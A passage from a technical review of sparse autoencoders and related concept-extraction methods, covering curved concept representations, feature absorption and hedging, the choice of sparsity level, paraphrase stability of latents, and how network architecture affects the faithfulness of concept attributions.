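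A better encoder removes little of the error. A step-by-step search for better coefficients, with the dictionary and the number of active latents fixed, lowered the unexplained variance by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The outputs of SAEs on earlier components of the model predicted at most about 10% of the total error. Engels and colleagues also suggested giving the SAE a side channel for a few directions that are active on nearly every input. Letting one dominant direction bypass the SAE helped in Qwen-2.5-7B, so this looks worthwhile for at least some models.

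### A circle in a dictionary of directions

The coefficient of a dictionary direction is a single number that can represent how strongly a concept is present, but some concepts need more than one number. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday, and a position on a circle takes two coordinates.

Four directions at right angles are enough to reconstruct every point on a circle of radius 1, with at most two of them active at once. But the L1 penalty is lower when an SAE uses more directions. For a point halfway between two neighboring directions of the four, the coefficients add up to 1.41, whereas a direction pointing straight at it needs a coefficient of 1. If each point is reconstructed exactly from its two nearest directions, the average sum over the circle is 1.27 with four directions, 1.05 with eight and 1.006 with 24.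 Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on such a circle in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. Each latent covered its own arc, and the loss fell slightly as the arcs became shorter and more numerous.

An explanation from such an SAE might list "Tuesday" and, more weakly, "Wednesday". It would not show that the two are neighbours on one circle, and the number of entries would depend on how many latents the SAE had available to represent that circle.

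Latents used for a curved concept are unavailable for other concepts. Michaud and colleagues modelled this by assuming that each latent represents one concept and that training divides the latents among concepts optimally. If every concept is simply on or off, an SAE with N latents learns the N most frequent concepts. Now suppose that the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that n latents reduce the loss on a curved concept to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the loss on the curved concept falls so slowly that new latents keep going to it, because they would reduce the loss even less on the remaining rare concepts. In a simulation where only the most frequent concept was curved, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million concepts and used the other 97 million latents on the curve.

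Nobody knows whether real SAEs behave this way, because α and β are unknown for real networks. The toy SAEs stopped improving after a few latents when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle. If real concepts vary in strength like this, crowding may be a minor problem.

### Which shapes each encoder can find

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that the encoder limits which concepts an SAE can find. With ReLU, a latent is active when a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a threshold, so it is active on one side of a flat boundary and inactive on the other. It can respond to a single concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all others. If "cold", "mild" and "hot" lie in that order on a straight line, no flat boundary separates "mild" from the other two. JumpReLU, a variant that sets a coefficient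 to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, has the same limitation.

A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest latents, so whether one is active depends on the others too. Hindupur and colleagues show that this lets TopK separate concepts by angle, even where a single flat boundary would fail. TopK still has trouble separating concepts that share a direction and differ only in magnitude. It also uses k latents for every input, although a concept such as truth may need one dimension and the day of the week needs two. ReLU and JumpReLU can activate more latents for some concepts than for others.

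Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder called SpaDE to handle both difficulties and report that it found concepts the others missed. SpaDE fits curved concepts better, but in a later comparison on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, a SpaDE SAE explained only about 62% of the variance, while most standard types reached about 85%.

### Days, years and colours in a language model

That comparison comes from *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), where "manifold" means a smooth curve or surface. The researchers collected activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B on sets of prompts that varied mainly in one quantity, such as the day, the year or a colour code. The days formed a circle, the years a helix and the colours a bowl-shaped surface. To test whether the model uses these shapes, the researchers gradually shifted an activation from the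 average for one value towards the average for the next, and the probabilities of the related words changed smoothly. Prompts this uniform make a clean curve more likely, and the researchers leave open whether real activations meet the strict mathematical definition of a manifold.

They then define what a good SAE would do. Let k be the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the curve, which is two for a circle. The SAE captures the curve if one fixed group S of at most k latents rebuilds every point h on it to within a small error ε:

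‖h − (sum of zᵢdᵢ over the latents i in S)‖ ≤ ε

A theorem guarantees this when exactly k dictionary directions span the flat space, the reconstruction is accurate, and the cosine between any two directions in the dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, that limit is 1/3, so any two directions must be at least about 70° apart. Neighbouring directions in the 24-latent circle are only 15° apart, with a cosine of 0.97. The theorem therefore does not cover dictionaries with many similar directions. It also assumes an ideal encoder rather than a trained one.

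A dictionary that fails to capture a curve can shatter or dilute it. In shattering, separate latents respond to separate stretches of the curve. In dilution, the groups of active latents overlap, but no small group covers the whole curve. Bhalla and colleagues produced both in artificial data made by adding points from 48 known shapes. A TopK SAE captured the shapes best with about four active latents. It shattered them with fewer and diluted them with many more.

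They next trained SAEs of five common types on activations from Llama-3.1-8B and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. On average, they found dilution, meaning that the reconstruction of a curve kept improving as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions the curve needs. To represent calendar years, most SAEs used some latents that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. An explanation of a prediction about 1987 might therefore list "ends in 7" and "1980s" without showing that they are parts of one representation of time.

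Splitting can also distort the ranking of concepts. If a concept adds 3 to a score through six latents that contribute 0.5 each, each of them ranks below a single latent that contributes 1. Each latent's attribution may be correct, but a reader who looks only at the top of the list will miss the most important concept.

### Testing the linear assumption on images

SAEs are based on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation is a sparse sum of nearly perpendicular directions, each matching a concept people understand. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) examined whether SAEs for image networks find such directions. They trained 27 SAEs, one for each combination of three SAE types, three image networks and three image datasets.

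They scored each latent by adapting the labelling test that Cunningham and colleagues used for text, in which the score is a correlation. They divided images into a 4 × 4 grid and had a model write a caption for each square. A language model then labelled the latent from five captioned images and predicted its activity on ten others.

All 27 SAEs explained between 89% and 99% of the variance, but their average interpretability scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The SAE with the lowest score explained 95% of the variance. Another measure, which rates how similar a latent's images are, did not correlate with these scores. Under the hypothesis, sparser SAEs should also have more nearly perpendicular directions, but their directions were less nearly perpendicular.

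This is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems. The ReLU SAEs had about half of their latents active at a time, so they were hardly sparse. Their directions may barely have changed in training, since their measured similarity was the same to four decimal places on all three sets of pictures. Sparsity hardly varied within each SAE type, so its correlation with other measures mostly reflects differences between the three designs. A caption can also leave out whatever a latent responds to, and Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may not be due to the SAE. Their survey of human raters supported the scoring method, with a correlation of 0.62, but it covered only two latents and 14 usable images, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87. The hypothesis could be right even though these SAEs failed to find the directions.

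### Treating several directions as one concept

If a concept is spread over many latents, researchers can try to find the group after training. Comparing the latents' directions doesn't work well, because latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead recorded which latents are active together. They set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and to −1 if it isn't, and fitted an Ising model, a tool from the physics of magnets:

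p(s) ∝ exp(sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs + sum of aᵢsᵢ)

The numbers aᵢ account for how often each latent is active. Jᵢⱼ is positive if two latents are active together more often than their individual rates would explain, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Strong values of either sign can indicate a shared concept. For example, latents for Monday and Thursday are both about days but would rarely be active at the same time. In a small test with three latents each for days, colours and temperature, the J values separated the concepts clearly, and so did a simpler measure of joint activity. The method also found an unanticipated group of latents concerned with uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround because latents that respond to several concepts blur the groups.

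A block-sparse featurizer (BSF) builds the groups into the dictionary from the start. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, divide the directions into blocks of b directions each. The encoder computes b coefficients for every block, and in the TopK version it keeps the k blocks whose lists of coefficients have the greatest length. The decoder adds up what these blocks contribute:

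ĥ = D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + …

Here z₁ is a list of b numbers and D₁ is a matrix with b directions. Because the coefficients in z₁ can be negative, two directions can reach the whole plane rather than only the wedge between them, which is all that non-negative coefficients allow. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) explains that a whole colour circle can then activate as one unit.

When the output is linear, concept attribution works as it does for single latents, and block g contributes (D_g z_g)·w. But "day of the week contributed 2" leaves out which day it was, so an explanation must also give the position within the block.

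On artificial data with known shapes, the blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. This test favoured BSFs because the data exactly followed the model they assume. On DINOv3, an image network trained without labels, blocks used about three dimensions on average even when they had 16 available.

BSFs also described DINOv3's activations in fewer bits than SAEs did, partly because they identify active blocks instead of single directions. Specifying which 10 of 1,000 blocks are active takes about 78 bits, whereas specifying which 30 of 3,000 latents are active takes about 239. Fel and colleagues also counted the bits for the coefficients, the dictionary and the remaining error, and the total was lowest with two to four directions per block. A shorter description is not necessarily closer to what the network computes.

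InceptionV1, an older image classifier, has neurons that each respond to curves of a particular orientation, and SAE latents divide the orientations in a similar way. A single block covered all the orientations, and Fel and colleagues conclude that the many SAE latents are an artefact of the method. However, the network's own neurons also divide up the circle of orientations, and good reconstruction can't show whether later layers use the whole circle or the separate pieces.

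Blocks don't always keep a concept together either. *A Deeper Analysis* found that two blocks can capture complementary parts of one artificial concept, according to Chang and Krutsylo (2026) in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*. Chang and Krutsylo try to prevent this with pictures in which people have outlined the objects. They take a block's starting directions from image patches that show one kind of object. During training, they also reward the block for being active on that object and for reconstructing the difference between the object and its surroundings.

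They trained 75 blocks on DINOv3 activations and had a language model judge whether pairs of the image regions that most strongly activated a block had something specific in common. It judged that 93% of the pairs did, compared with 68% for a BSF trained with the same rewards but without the special starting directions. The method also helped with objects the researchers had left out of the guidance. For these, the best single block detected 66% of the image crops containing the object, compared with 59% for the comparison BSF, at a false-positive rate of about 5% for both. However, the guidance makes the blocks less faithful to the base network because it pushes them towards categories that people chose, whether or not the network uses those categories.

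## How does the sparsity setting change the explanation?

An SAE limited to one latent describes the school bus as "wheel". One limited to two describes it as "wheel" and "yellow". The picture and the base network are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the sparsity setting. The analyst picks this setting before training, either as k or through the penalty weight λ.

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that the wrong L0 changes what the latents represent, so a latent with a clear label may combine several concepts. Researchers usually present the choice of L0 as a trade-off, plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the type of SAE with the lowest curve. If the paper is right, these plots are misleading, because they suggest that any reasonably low L0 is acceptable and that a lower one only makes the reconstruction a little worse.

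### How "animal" disappears from pictures of dogs

Sparsity can remove a concept from an explanation even when the reconstruction is perfect. Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, each with strength 1 when the concept is present, and 30% of the animal pictures show dogs. Suppose an output score gains 2 from "animal" and 1 from "dog", so every picture of a dog scores 3.

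One SAE has a separate latent for each concept. In another, the "dog" latent's direction is the sum of the "dog" and "animal" directions, and the "animal" latent is active only on animals other than dogs.

| | Separate latents | "Animal" folded into "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Animal pictures that activate "animal" | 100% | 70% |
| Animal pictures that activate "dog" | 30% | 30% |
| Average L0 on animal pictures | 1.3 | 1.0 |
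| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Contribution of "animal" to a dog's score | 2 | 0 |
| Contribution of "dog" to a dog's score | 1 | 3 |

Both explanations are complete, because the contributions in each add up to 3. But with the folded latents, the explanation assigns "animal" no contribution to the score of a dog. Ablating the "animal" latent would not reveal this mistake, since the latent is already inactive on dog pictures. For a cat, "animal" contributes 2 in both SAEs. A reader who compared the two animals would conclude that the network treats cats, but not dogs, as animals, although it computes both scores in the same way.

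Training favours the folded version. If every direction has length 1, folding lowers the average sum of coefficients from 1.3 to 1.12, which lowers the L1 penalty. Under TopK, folding frees one place on every dog picture, which another latent can use to reduce the error. An ordinary ReLU encoder can produce the exception for dogs by subtracting the strength of "dog" from the strength of "animal", which gives 1 − 0 = 1 for a cat and 1 − 1 = 0 for a dog.

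Researchers call this feature absorption. *SAEBench* gives the example of a latent for "starts with S" that is active on 95% of the tokens starting with S but not on an arbitrary 5%, for which other latents have absorbed the property. The benchmark measures absorption using the first letters of words, because the right answer is known for every token. It finds the main latents for each letter, then looks for tokens where they don't fully represent the letter and other latents represent the rest. Results for spelling may not apply to concepts like "animal", though.

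Absorption can also be partial, meaning that the general latent stays active but becomes weaker. *Feature Hedging* (2025) explains that *SAEBench* has a separate score for these cases. If "animal" had only half its strength on dogs, its contribution in the explanation would be 1 instead of 2, which is harder to notice than a missing concept.

### A dictionary with too few latents

In the example above, the dictionary had room for both concepts. Now suppose it has a single latent for "animal" and "dog", with no offsets. If the latent points exactly along "animal", the SAE loses the "dog" part of every dog picture, and the average squared error is 0.30. Turning the latent about 20° towards "dog" lowers the error to 0.19, so training will move it in that direction.

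The resulting latent is active on all animals, and anyone looking at its top pictures would probably label it "animal". But when the SAE reconstructs a cat, it now adds "dog" with a strength of about 0.33. For an output that depends only on "dog", the explanation would list "animal" as contributing 0.33 to the cat's score, when the true score is 0. The reconstruction error cancels this contribution exactly, but the list of concepts omits the error.

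This is feature hedging, in which a dictionary with fewer latents than the network has concepts blends concepts that tend to occur together. More latents would fix the hedging in this example but not the absorption, because folding lowers L0 even when every concept has a latent.

Hedging may affect the very small SAE that did best in Kumar and Ahuja's comparison on ResNet-50. Its high faithfulness score doesn't rule this out, since blended directions can still predict the class scores.

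### Experiments with known concepts

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that a low L0 causes similar blending even when the dictionary has a latent for every concept. They used artificial activations for which they knew the true concepts and the true L0, which is the average number of concepts present at once.

In their smallest model, five perpendicular concepts are each present on 40% of the inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One of the concepts tends to occur together with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. The researchers then initialized an SAE at this correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from the solution, and the latents for the other four concepts each took on part of the shared concept's direction. When the shared concept instead tended to be absent when the others were present, their latents took on a negative component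 of its direction. When the concepts were uncorrelated, the latents did not mix directions in this way.

Negative correlations are common in language. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's example, Harry Potter has nothing to do with French poetry, so a "French poetry" latent could contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter". The latent's concept attribution would then include an effect that readers would not guess from its label.

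A larger model had 50 concepts with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. With an L0 of 11, the latents recovered all the concepts. With an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong to some degree. With an L0 of 18, some latents blended concepts, but many were still correct.

At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a lower average squared reconstruction error (2.73) than an SAE that the researchers had built from the true directions (4.88). An analyst who plotted error against L0 would therefore have preferred the trained SAE's blended dictionary to the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that, for a simple SAE with two latents of which only one may be active, the correct dictionary does not minimise the expected error if the two concepts sometimes occur together.

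Setting L0 too high causes trouble for a different reason. In the school bus example, a picture with a wheel and nothing yellow might have the activation (2, 0). If only one latent may be active, only a direction along (1, 0) can rebuild it exactly. If two may be active, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), each with a coefficient of 1, also rebuild it exactly, though neither matches a concept. The training objective then doesn't favor the "wheel" direction over this pair.

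Starting training with L0 too high did less lasting harm than starting with it too low. When L0 started at 20 and was gradually lowered to 11, the SAE still learned the right concepts, but when it started at 2 and was raised to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

### Choosing L0 for a language model

Nobody knows the true L0 of a real network, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of blending that doesn't depend on it. Two latents that contain parts of the same concepts usually point in more similar directions. The researchers therefore compute

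c = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of dictionary directions

The analyst trains SAEs with many values of L0 and looks for the one where c is lowest, or the one just before c rises steeply as L0 falls.

They tried this with SAEs of 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, c rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. They checked this with sparse probing, in which a simple classifier tries to detect a labelled concept from only a few latents. Across more than 100 of these tasks, performance peaked at about the same L0. Many of the SAEs on Neuronpedia, an online collection, have an L0 below 100, so they conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

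That conclusion goes further than the evidence, which covers three layers of two small models and what the researchers call a cursory search of the collection. At one Gemma layer, the curve had no clear optimum because it was nearly flat over a wide range above 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that c is better at ruling out an L0 that is far too low than at finding the best one, and they recommend combining it with probing where labelled data exist. Since c is an average over more than 500 million pairs, it also can't show whether any particular latent is a blend.

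A single L0 may not suit all latents. Projections of Gemma's activations onto the dictionary directions suggested that some latents were purer at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others were more mixed. The researchers suspect that 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others.

These results might also explain why the directions in the sparser image SAEs that Chiaburu and colleagues studied were further from perpendicular. If a low L0 blends concepts, we would expect this pattern even if the linear representation hypothesis is true.

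### Latents that drop out when a text is reworded

A higher k also has a drawback, according to *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). It can reduce a latent's sensitivity, which is how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. The researchers measured this in TopK SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and people checked that they kept the original meaning.

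The researchers trained three SAEs for each combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of k. For rare latents, which they define as active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.591 at k = 64 and 0.497 at k = 128. Dictionary size made little difference, with averages between 0.570 and 0.589. In the largest dictionary, reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 over the same range of k, so an analyst choosing k by error alone would have picked the setting with the least stable rare latents.

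Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to the TopK cutoff, which keeps only the k highest-scoring latents. A latent just above the cutoff can fall below it when a paraphrase slightly raises other latents' scores, even if its own score hardly changes. The kth and (k+1)th highest scores differed by less than 0.01 for 54% of the texts with k = 128, compared with 10% with k = 32. Active latents nearest the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

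An explanation limited to a fixed number of concepts can omit one that is present in the text. If the explanation of one sentence lists "irony" and the explanation of its paraphrase does not, the network may still have represented irony almost equally strongly in both.

A small k doesn't necessarily give more reliable explanations. Sensitivity counts only the latents that were active on the original text, and a small k excludes most of the weak ones. The average may therefore fall at larger k partly because weaker latents are included, rather than because the same latents become less stable. The measurement also used one average activation vector per text, although the SAEs were trained on the activations of single tokens. A latent that responds to a particular word should also become inactive when the paraphrase replaces that word.

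To repair the problem, Huang and colleagues add a term to the training objective. For every latent i that is active on the original text, it is

max(0, γ − (aᵢ − B))

Here aᵢ is the latent's score on the paraphrase, B summarises the eight scores just below the paraphrase's cutoff, and γ is a small margin. The term is zero once aᵢ exceeds B by at least γ.

On texts not used to design the method, the sensitivity of rare latents rose 8.8 percentage points, from 0.467 to 0.555, while the reconstruction error barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.888. Sensitivity rose only 1.7 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B and fell 0.8 points in Gemma-2-9B.

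Even the GPT-2 result may overstate the improvement. In a separate check, the repair raised the share of true paraphrases on which rare latents stayed active from 69.0% to 75.5%. But it also raised the share of paraphrases of unrelated texts on which they were active from 45.2% to 50.7%, so most of the gain seems to come from latents being active more often in general. The repair also didn't change the crowding at the cutoff. A different training term halved the crowding, but it made sensitivity worse and quadrupled the reconstruction error. So although crowding predicts which latents drop out, reducing it isn't enough to keep them active.

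Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's findings support a larger L0, while Huang and colleagues found a drawback to raising it. The two results are compatible because the first concerns whether a latent's direction is correct and the second concerns whether the latent stays active when the wording changes. Nobody has measured both on the same SAEs, so the best compromise is unclear.

### How many concepts an image classifier needs

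The SAEs in these experiments describe a network but play no part in its predictions. In FaCT, the classifier computes its output from the SAE's reconstruction, so the sparsity setting also affects the classifier's accuracy. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues trained SAEs with k = 8, 16 and 32 at several layers of two convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

The value of k applies separately to each position in the image, and different positions can activate different latents, so an image can activate many more than k concepts in total. The researchers found that accuracy rises with this total. Earlier layers need more concepts for the same accuracy. This is plausible because concepts at earlier layers tend to be simple, such as curves and colours, and it takes more of them to describe an object.

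The final models used k = 16 at the last block of both convolutional networks and k = 32 at the earlier blocks. The transformer used k = 32 at the last three blocks but needed k = 64 at the fourth of its ten blocks, where lower values led to low accuracy. In the main comparison, the classifiers lost less than 3% accuracy relative to the original networks.

Readers can understand a prediction without looking at every active concept, since far fewer account for 80% of the positive contributions to a class score. However, the 80% cutoff is another choice by the analyst, and it leaves out concepts that the model used.

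Accuracy is a better basis for choosing k than a reconstruction plot, because it shows how much sparsity reduces performance on the actual task. But it still can't reveal absorption. In the dog example, both SAEs reconstruct every activation exactly, so a classifier would be equally accurate with either one, whether or not its explanations include "animal".

### Designs that reduce the problem

Some newer SAEs don't require every input to activate the same number of latents. BatchTopK pools the latents' scores over a batch of b inputs and keeps the b × k largest. A complicated input can then activate more latents than a simple one, as long as the average across the batch is k. After training, a single threshold for all latents replaces the ranking, so the explanation of one input no longer depends on the other inputs in the batch.

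JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, which helps if different latents need different cutoffs. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, a wide range of penalty weights gave JumpReLU an L0 close to the true value of 11, so the analyst's choice of weight mattered less. On Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed similarly at low L0, but JumpReLU was much better at sparse probing at high L0. But latents can still drop out even with learned thresholds. In a published JumpReLU SAE that Huang and colleagues examined, 62% of the active latents nearest their thresholds dropped out after rewording, compared with 1.5% of those farthest away.

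Matryoshka SAEs address absorption more directly. They train several dictionaries of increasing size, each contained in the next, and every one has to reconstruct the activations on its own. If the smallest dictionary has a latent for "animal" but none for "dog", it must use "animal" on dog pictures too, or it would reconstruct them badly. But the smallest dictionary is also narrow, so reducing absorption this way may increase hedging. The calculation with a single latent suggests that the "animal" direction may lean towards "dog".

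*SAEBench* compared these three designs with four others, using more than 200 SAEs for middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with average L0s from 20 to 1,000. Matryoshka SAEs, which in this comparison also used the BatchTopK rule, did best on five of the eight measures, especially at an L0 between 40 and 200. They had the least absorption and did best on sparse probing and on three tests of whether different concepts have separate latents. One of these tests changes latents so that the model places Paris in Japan, then checks that it still gives French as the language spoken there.

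Their lead grew with the size of the dictionary, but they did slightly worse on traditional measures such as reconstruction. An analyst who compared only error and L0 would have rejected the design that did best on most of the other tests. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso likewise found that the correct dictionary had the larger error in artificial data.

*SAEBench* advises developers to compare designs at several L0 values between 20 and 200, because many of its scores depend strongly on sparsity. A new design tested at only one L0 might look better just because that L0 suits the test. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) instead fixes the target L0 in a separate pilot run and then reports results for five newly trained SAEs, so the final runs can't influence the choice.

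Some of the scores are also noisy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports how much they vary between repeats. One test removes the latents most relevant to one class and checks whether this harms a classifier for that class more than classifiers for other classes. With only two latents removed, the standard deviation was 20% of the average score, so a small lead on that version means little. Another test removes latents to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as a person's gender when recognising their profession. With 20 latents removed, the number *SAEBench* concentrates on, the standard deviation was only 3%.

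### Has anyone checked a rule against the truth?

The evidence that c is lowest at the true L0 comes only from artificial data. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's model with 50 concepts, the true L0 was 11, and c was lowest there for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU. The result held approximately when they squeezed the 50 concepts into 40 dimensions, which forced the directions to overlap, as they are thought to do in real networks.

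The rule also worked in a narrower sense when the dictionary had only 25 latents for the 50 concepts. The 25 most frequent concepts have an average L0 of 7.6, and c was lowest near that value. Even near that L0, the latents contained parts of the concepts that had no latent of their own. A minimum in c can therefore identify the best L0 for a given dictionary, but it doesn't show that the dictionary is correct.

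A theoretical result suggests that choosing L0 well may not be enough to recover a network's true concepts. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find that when a network superposes its concepts, SAEs generally can't recover them fully unless they are extremely sparse. The perfect recovery in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main experiment doesn't contradict this, because its 50 concepts fit in 100 dimensions without superposition. Cui and colleagues propose reweighting the training objective to favour the underlying concepts over mixtures of them, and report that this made latents easier to interpret.

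Other rules for choosing L0 have practical drawbacks. One is to choose the SAE that gives the shortest description of the data, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that this works only for comparing SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction, so it can't select an L0 for a dictionary of a given size. Another is to add latents to each input until their combined length approaches that of the activation. This rule has its own setting, which can affect L0, and it seems to produce much higher values than most analysts consider practical.

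For language models, the evidence for c is its agreement with sparse probing. This evidence is useful, but the probing tasks test whether latents match concepts that people have labelled, and the base network may use different concepts. In the dog example, the "true" L0 is 1.3 only if the network uses "animal" separately when it processes a dog. If all the later layers used "dog" as one indivisible property, an L0 of 1.0 would be better and the folded latent would be the faithful one. To find out which is the case, researchers would have to change the "animal" part of a dog's activation without changing the "dog" part, and see whether the output changes as it does for other animals.

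## How does the architecture of the explained network change the explanation?

Two networks trained for the same task can get different explanations even if the analyst uses the same method on both. The method may not run on one network. If it runs on both, it may describe one more faithfully than the other, or find different concepts in each. These effects are easy to confuse. For example, a poor explanation may only mean that the analyst used a method designed for another kind of network.

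For images, the main contrast is between convolutional networks and vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, while a vision transformer cuts it into patches and passes information between them through a mechanism called attention.

### Methods that only run on some networks

The factorisation in CRAFT and ICE allows no negative numbers in the concept directions or their coefficients. This suits layers that end in ReLU, but the activations of vision transformers contain negative numbers, so Kumar and Ahuja could not use either method on those models.

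Suppose the activation is (3, −1) and the score is h·w with w = (1, 2), so the score is 3 − 2 = 1. The closest non-negative reconstruction is (3, 0), which has a score of 3. Adding concepts doesn't help, because no sum of non-negative numbers equals −1. An SAE avoids the problem because only its coefficients have to be non-negative, so it can use a direction such as (0, −1).

Kumar and Ahuja tested explanation methods on a transformer that estimates a person's age from a photograph. They left out five of their seven methods because CRAFT and ICE need non-negative activations, MCD is incompatible with vision transformers, HU-MCD requires changes to the network, and ConceptSHAP works only for classification. The age computed from CDISCO's explanation differed from the network's estimate by 32.6 years on average, compared with 3.67 years for the SAE. The network's estimates were off by 5.14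 years on average, so even the SAE's error was about 70% as large as the network's.

Some ways of displaying concepts also depend on the architecture. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues note that enlarged low-resolution heatmaps don't carry over to vision transformers, probably because attention can move information away from the patch where it started.

### What blocks exact attribution in deeper layers

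A concept in any layer before the last linear layer affects the output through later operations, some of which make it hard to divide the output exactly among the concepts.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues explain that ReLU multiplies each number by 1 or 0, depending on the input. For any one input, a stack of linear layers and ReLUs without offsets therefore multiplies the activation by a single matrix, so the contributions add up exactly despite the ReLUs.

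Bias terms make it ambiguous how much each concept contributes to an output. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(wheel + yellow − 2), with "wheel" at 3 and "yellow" at 1. The concepts add up to 4 and the bias subtracts 2, so the output is 2. Splitting the bias equally between the concepts attributes 2 to "wheel" and 0 to "yellow", while splitting it in proportion to their values attributes 1.5 and 0.5. Ablation gives a third result, since removing "wheel" lowers the output by 2 and removing "yellow" lowers it by 1, for a total of 3, which is more than the output itself.

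Parchami-Araghi and colleagues removed the offsets from both the network and the SAE, but some of their SAEs then had latents that were active on more than 60% of the activations. At early layers, a few were active on every image, and deleting them sharply reduced accuracy. They suspect that these latents represent the average activation, which an offset would normally supply. If so, the constant part remains, but it appears in the explanation as a concept that every image contains.

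Transformers also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of an activation's entries and divides by their spread. The divisor therefore depends on every concept in the activation. A simpler version divides only by the vector's length. In the school bus example, h = (3, 1) has length 3.16, so the score falls from 5 to 1.58, with 0.95 from "wheel" and 0.63 from "yellow". Removing "wheel" leaves (0, 1), which has length 1, so the score rises to 2 even though the contribution of "wheel" was positive. ResNet-50 and many other convolutional networks instead use batch normalisation, which divides by fixed numbers after training and so adds only another offset.

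Attention creates a similar problem. For each patch i, it computes a weighted average of information from all patches:

outᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + …

Here vⱼ is the information from patch j, and the weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1. The network computes these weights from the activations, so a concept can affect the output both by adding information and by changing a weight. Suppose one patch contains "wheel", which is worth 4 points before weighting, and the other patches add nothing. If "road" in the same patch raises the patch's weight from 0.5 to 0.9, the score rises from 2 to 3.6. An explanation that treats the weights as fixed assigns 3.6 to "wheel" and nothing to "road", although removing "road" would lower the score by 1.6.

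Holding the attention weights and normalization divisors fixed makes the concepts' contributions add up, apart from the bias terms, but it leaves out how the concepts affect those weights and divisors. Networks built from B-cos layers, including transformers, give exact sums, though the matrices used to compute them also depend on the input.

### How faithful the same method is on three networks

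Kumar and Ahuja also ran their object-classification test on VGG11 and InceptionV3, two other convolutional networks. Like ResNet-50, both had learned from the large ImageNet collection before further training on Caltech-101. The SAE's results under SURF, which predicts the class scores from the explanation alone, were:

| | ResNet-50 | VGG11 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in probabilities | 0.195 | 0.567 | 0.226 |
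| Error in raw scores | 1.04 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Same top class (%) | 99.2 | 62.4 | 72.0 |
| Rank correlation | 0.366 | 0.504 | 0.770 |

ResNet-50 ranks first on the error in probabilities and on the top class, but last on the other two measures. This can happen if its highest score is usually far above the rest. An error of 1 in every score can't change the top class if the gap is 8, but errors of 0.5 can if the gap is 0.3. Kumar and Ahuja similarly suggest that VGG11 and InceptionV3 have more finely graded probabilities, so small errors in the raw scores matter more.

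There is no single answer to which network the SAE explains best, because raw-score errors depend on each network's scale and rank correlation counts even swaps between nearly tied classes. The ResNet-50 explanation is the most reliable for understanding why the top class scored highest, but InceptionV3's is better for understanding how the alternatives ranked.

The choice of network also affects which method looks best. The SAE had the lowest error in probabilities and raw scores on all three networks, but how often each method matched the network's top class varied. On ResNet-50, ICE, MCD and the SAE all matched it about 99% of the time. On VGG11, ICE matched it for 93.7% of images and MCD for 83.3%, well ahead of the SAE's 62.4%. On InceptionV3, MCD reached 89.1% and ICE only 50.3%. CRAFT fell from 90.6% on ResNet-50 to 51.0% on VGG11 and 8.4% on InceptionV3. A developer who tested only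 on ResNet-50 would have missed most of these differences.

These results don't yet establish that architecture causes the differences. The SAE's fixed size and sparsity setting may suit one network better than another. Kumar and Ahuja also report only one result per network and method, so we can't see how much the results vary between training runs. In another of their tests, on a smaller convolutional network called MobileNetV2, MCD's explanation predicted the presence or absence of facial attributes with 96.6% agreement, compared with 81.9% for the SAE. But the task changed along with the network, so either could be responsible.

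### How many latents each network needed

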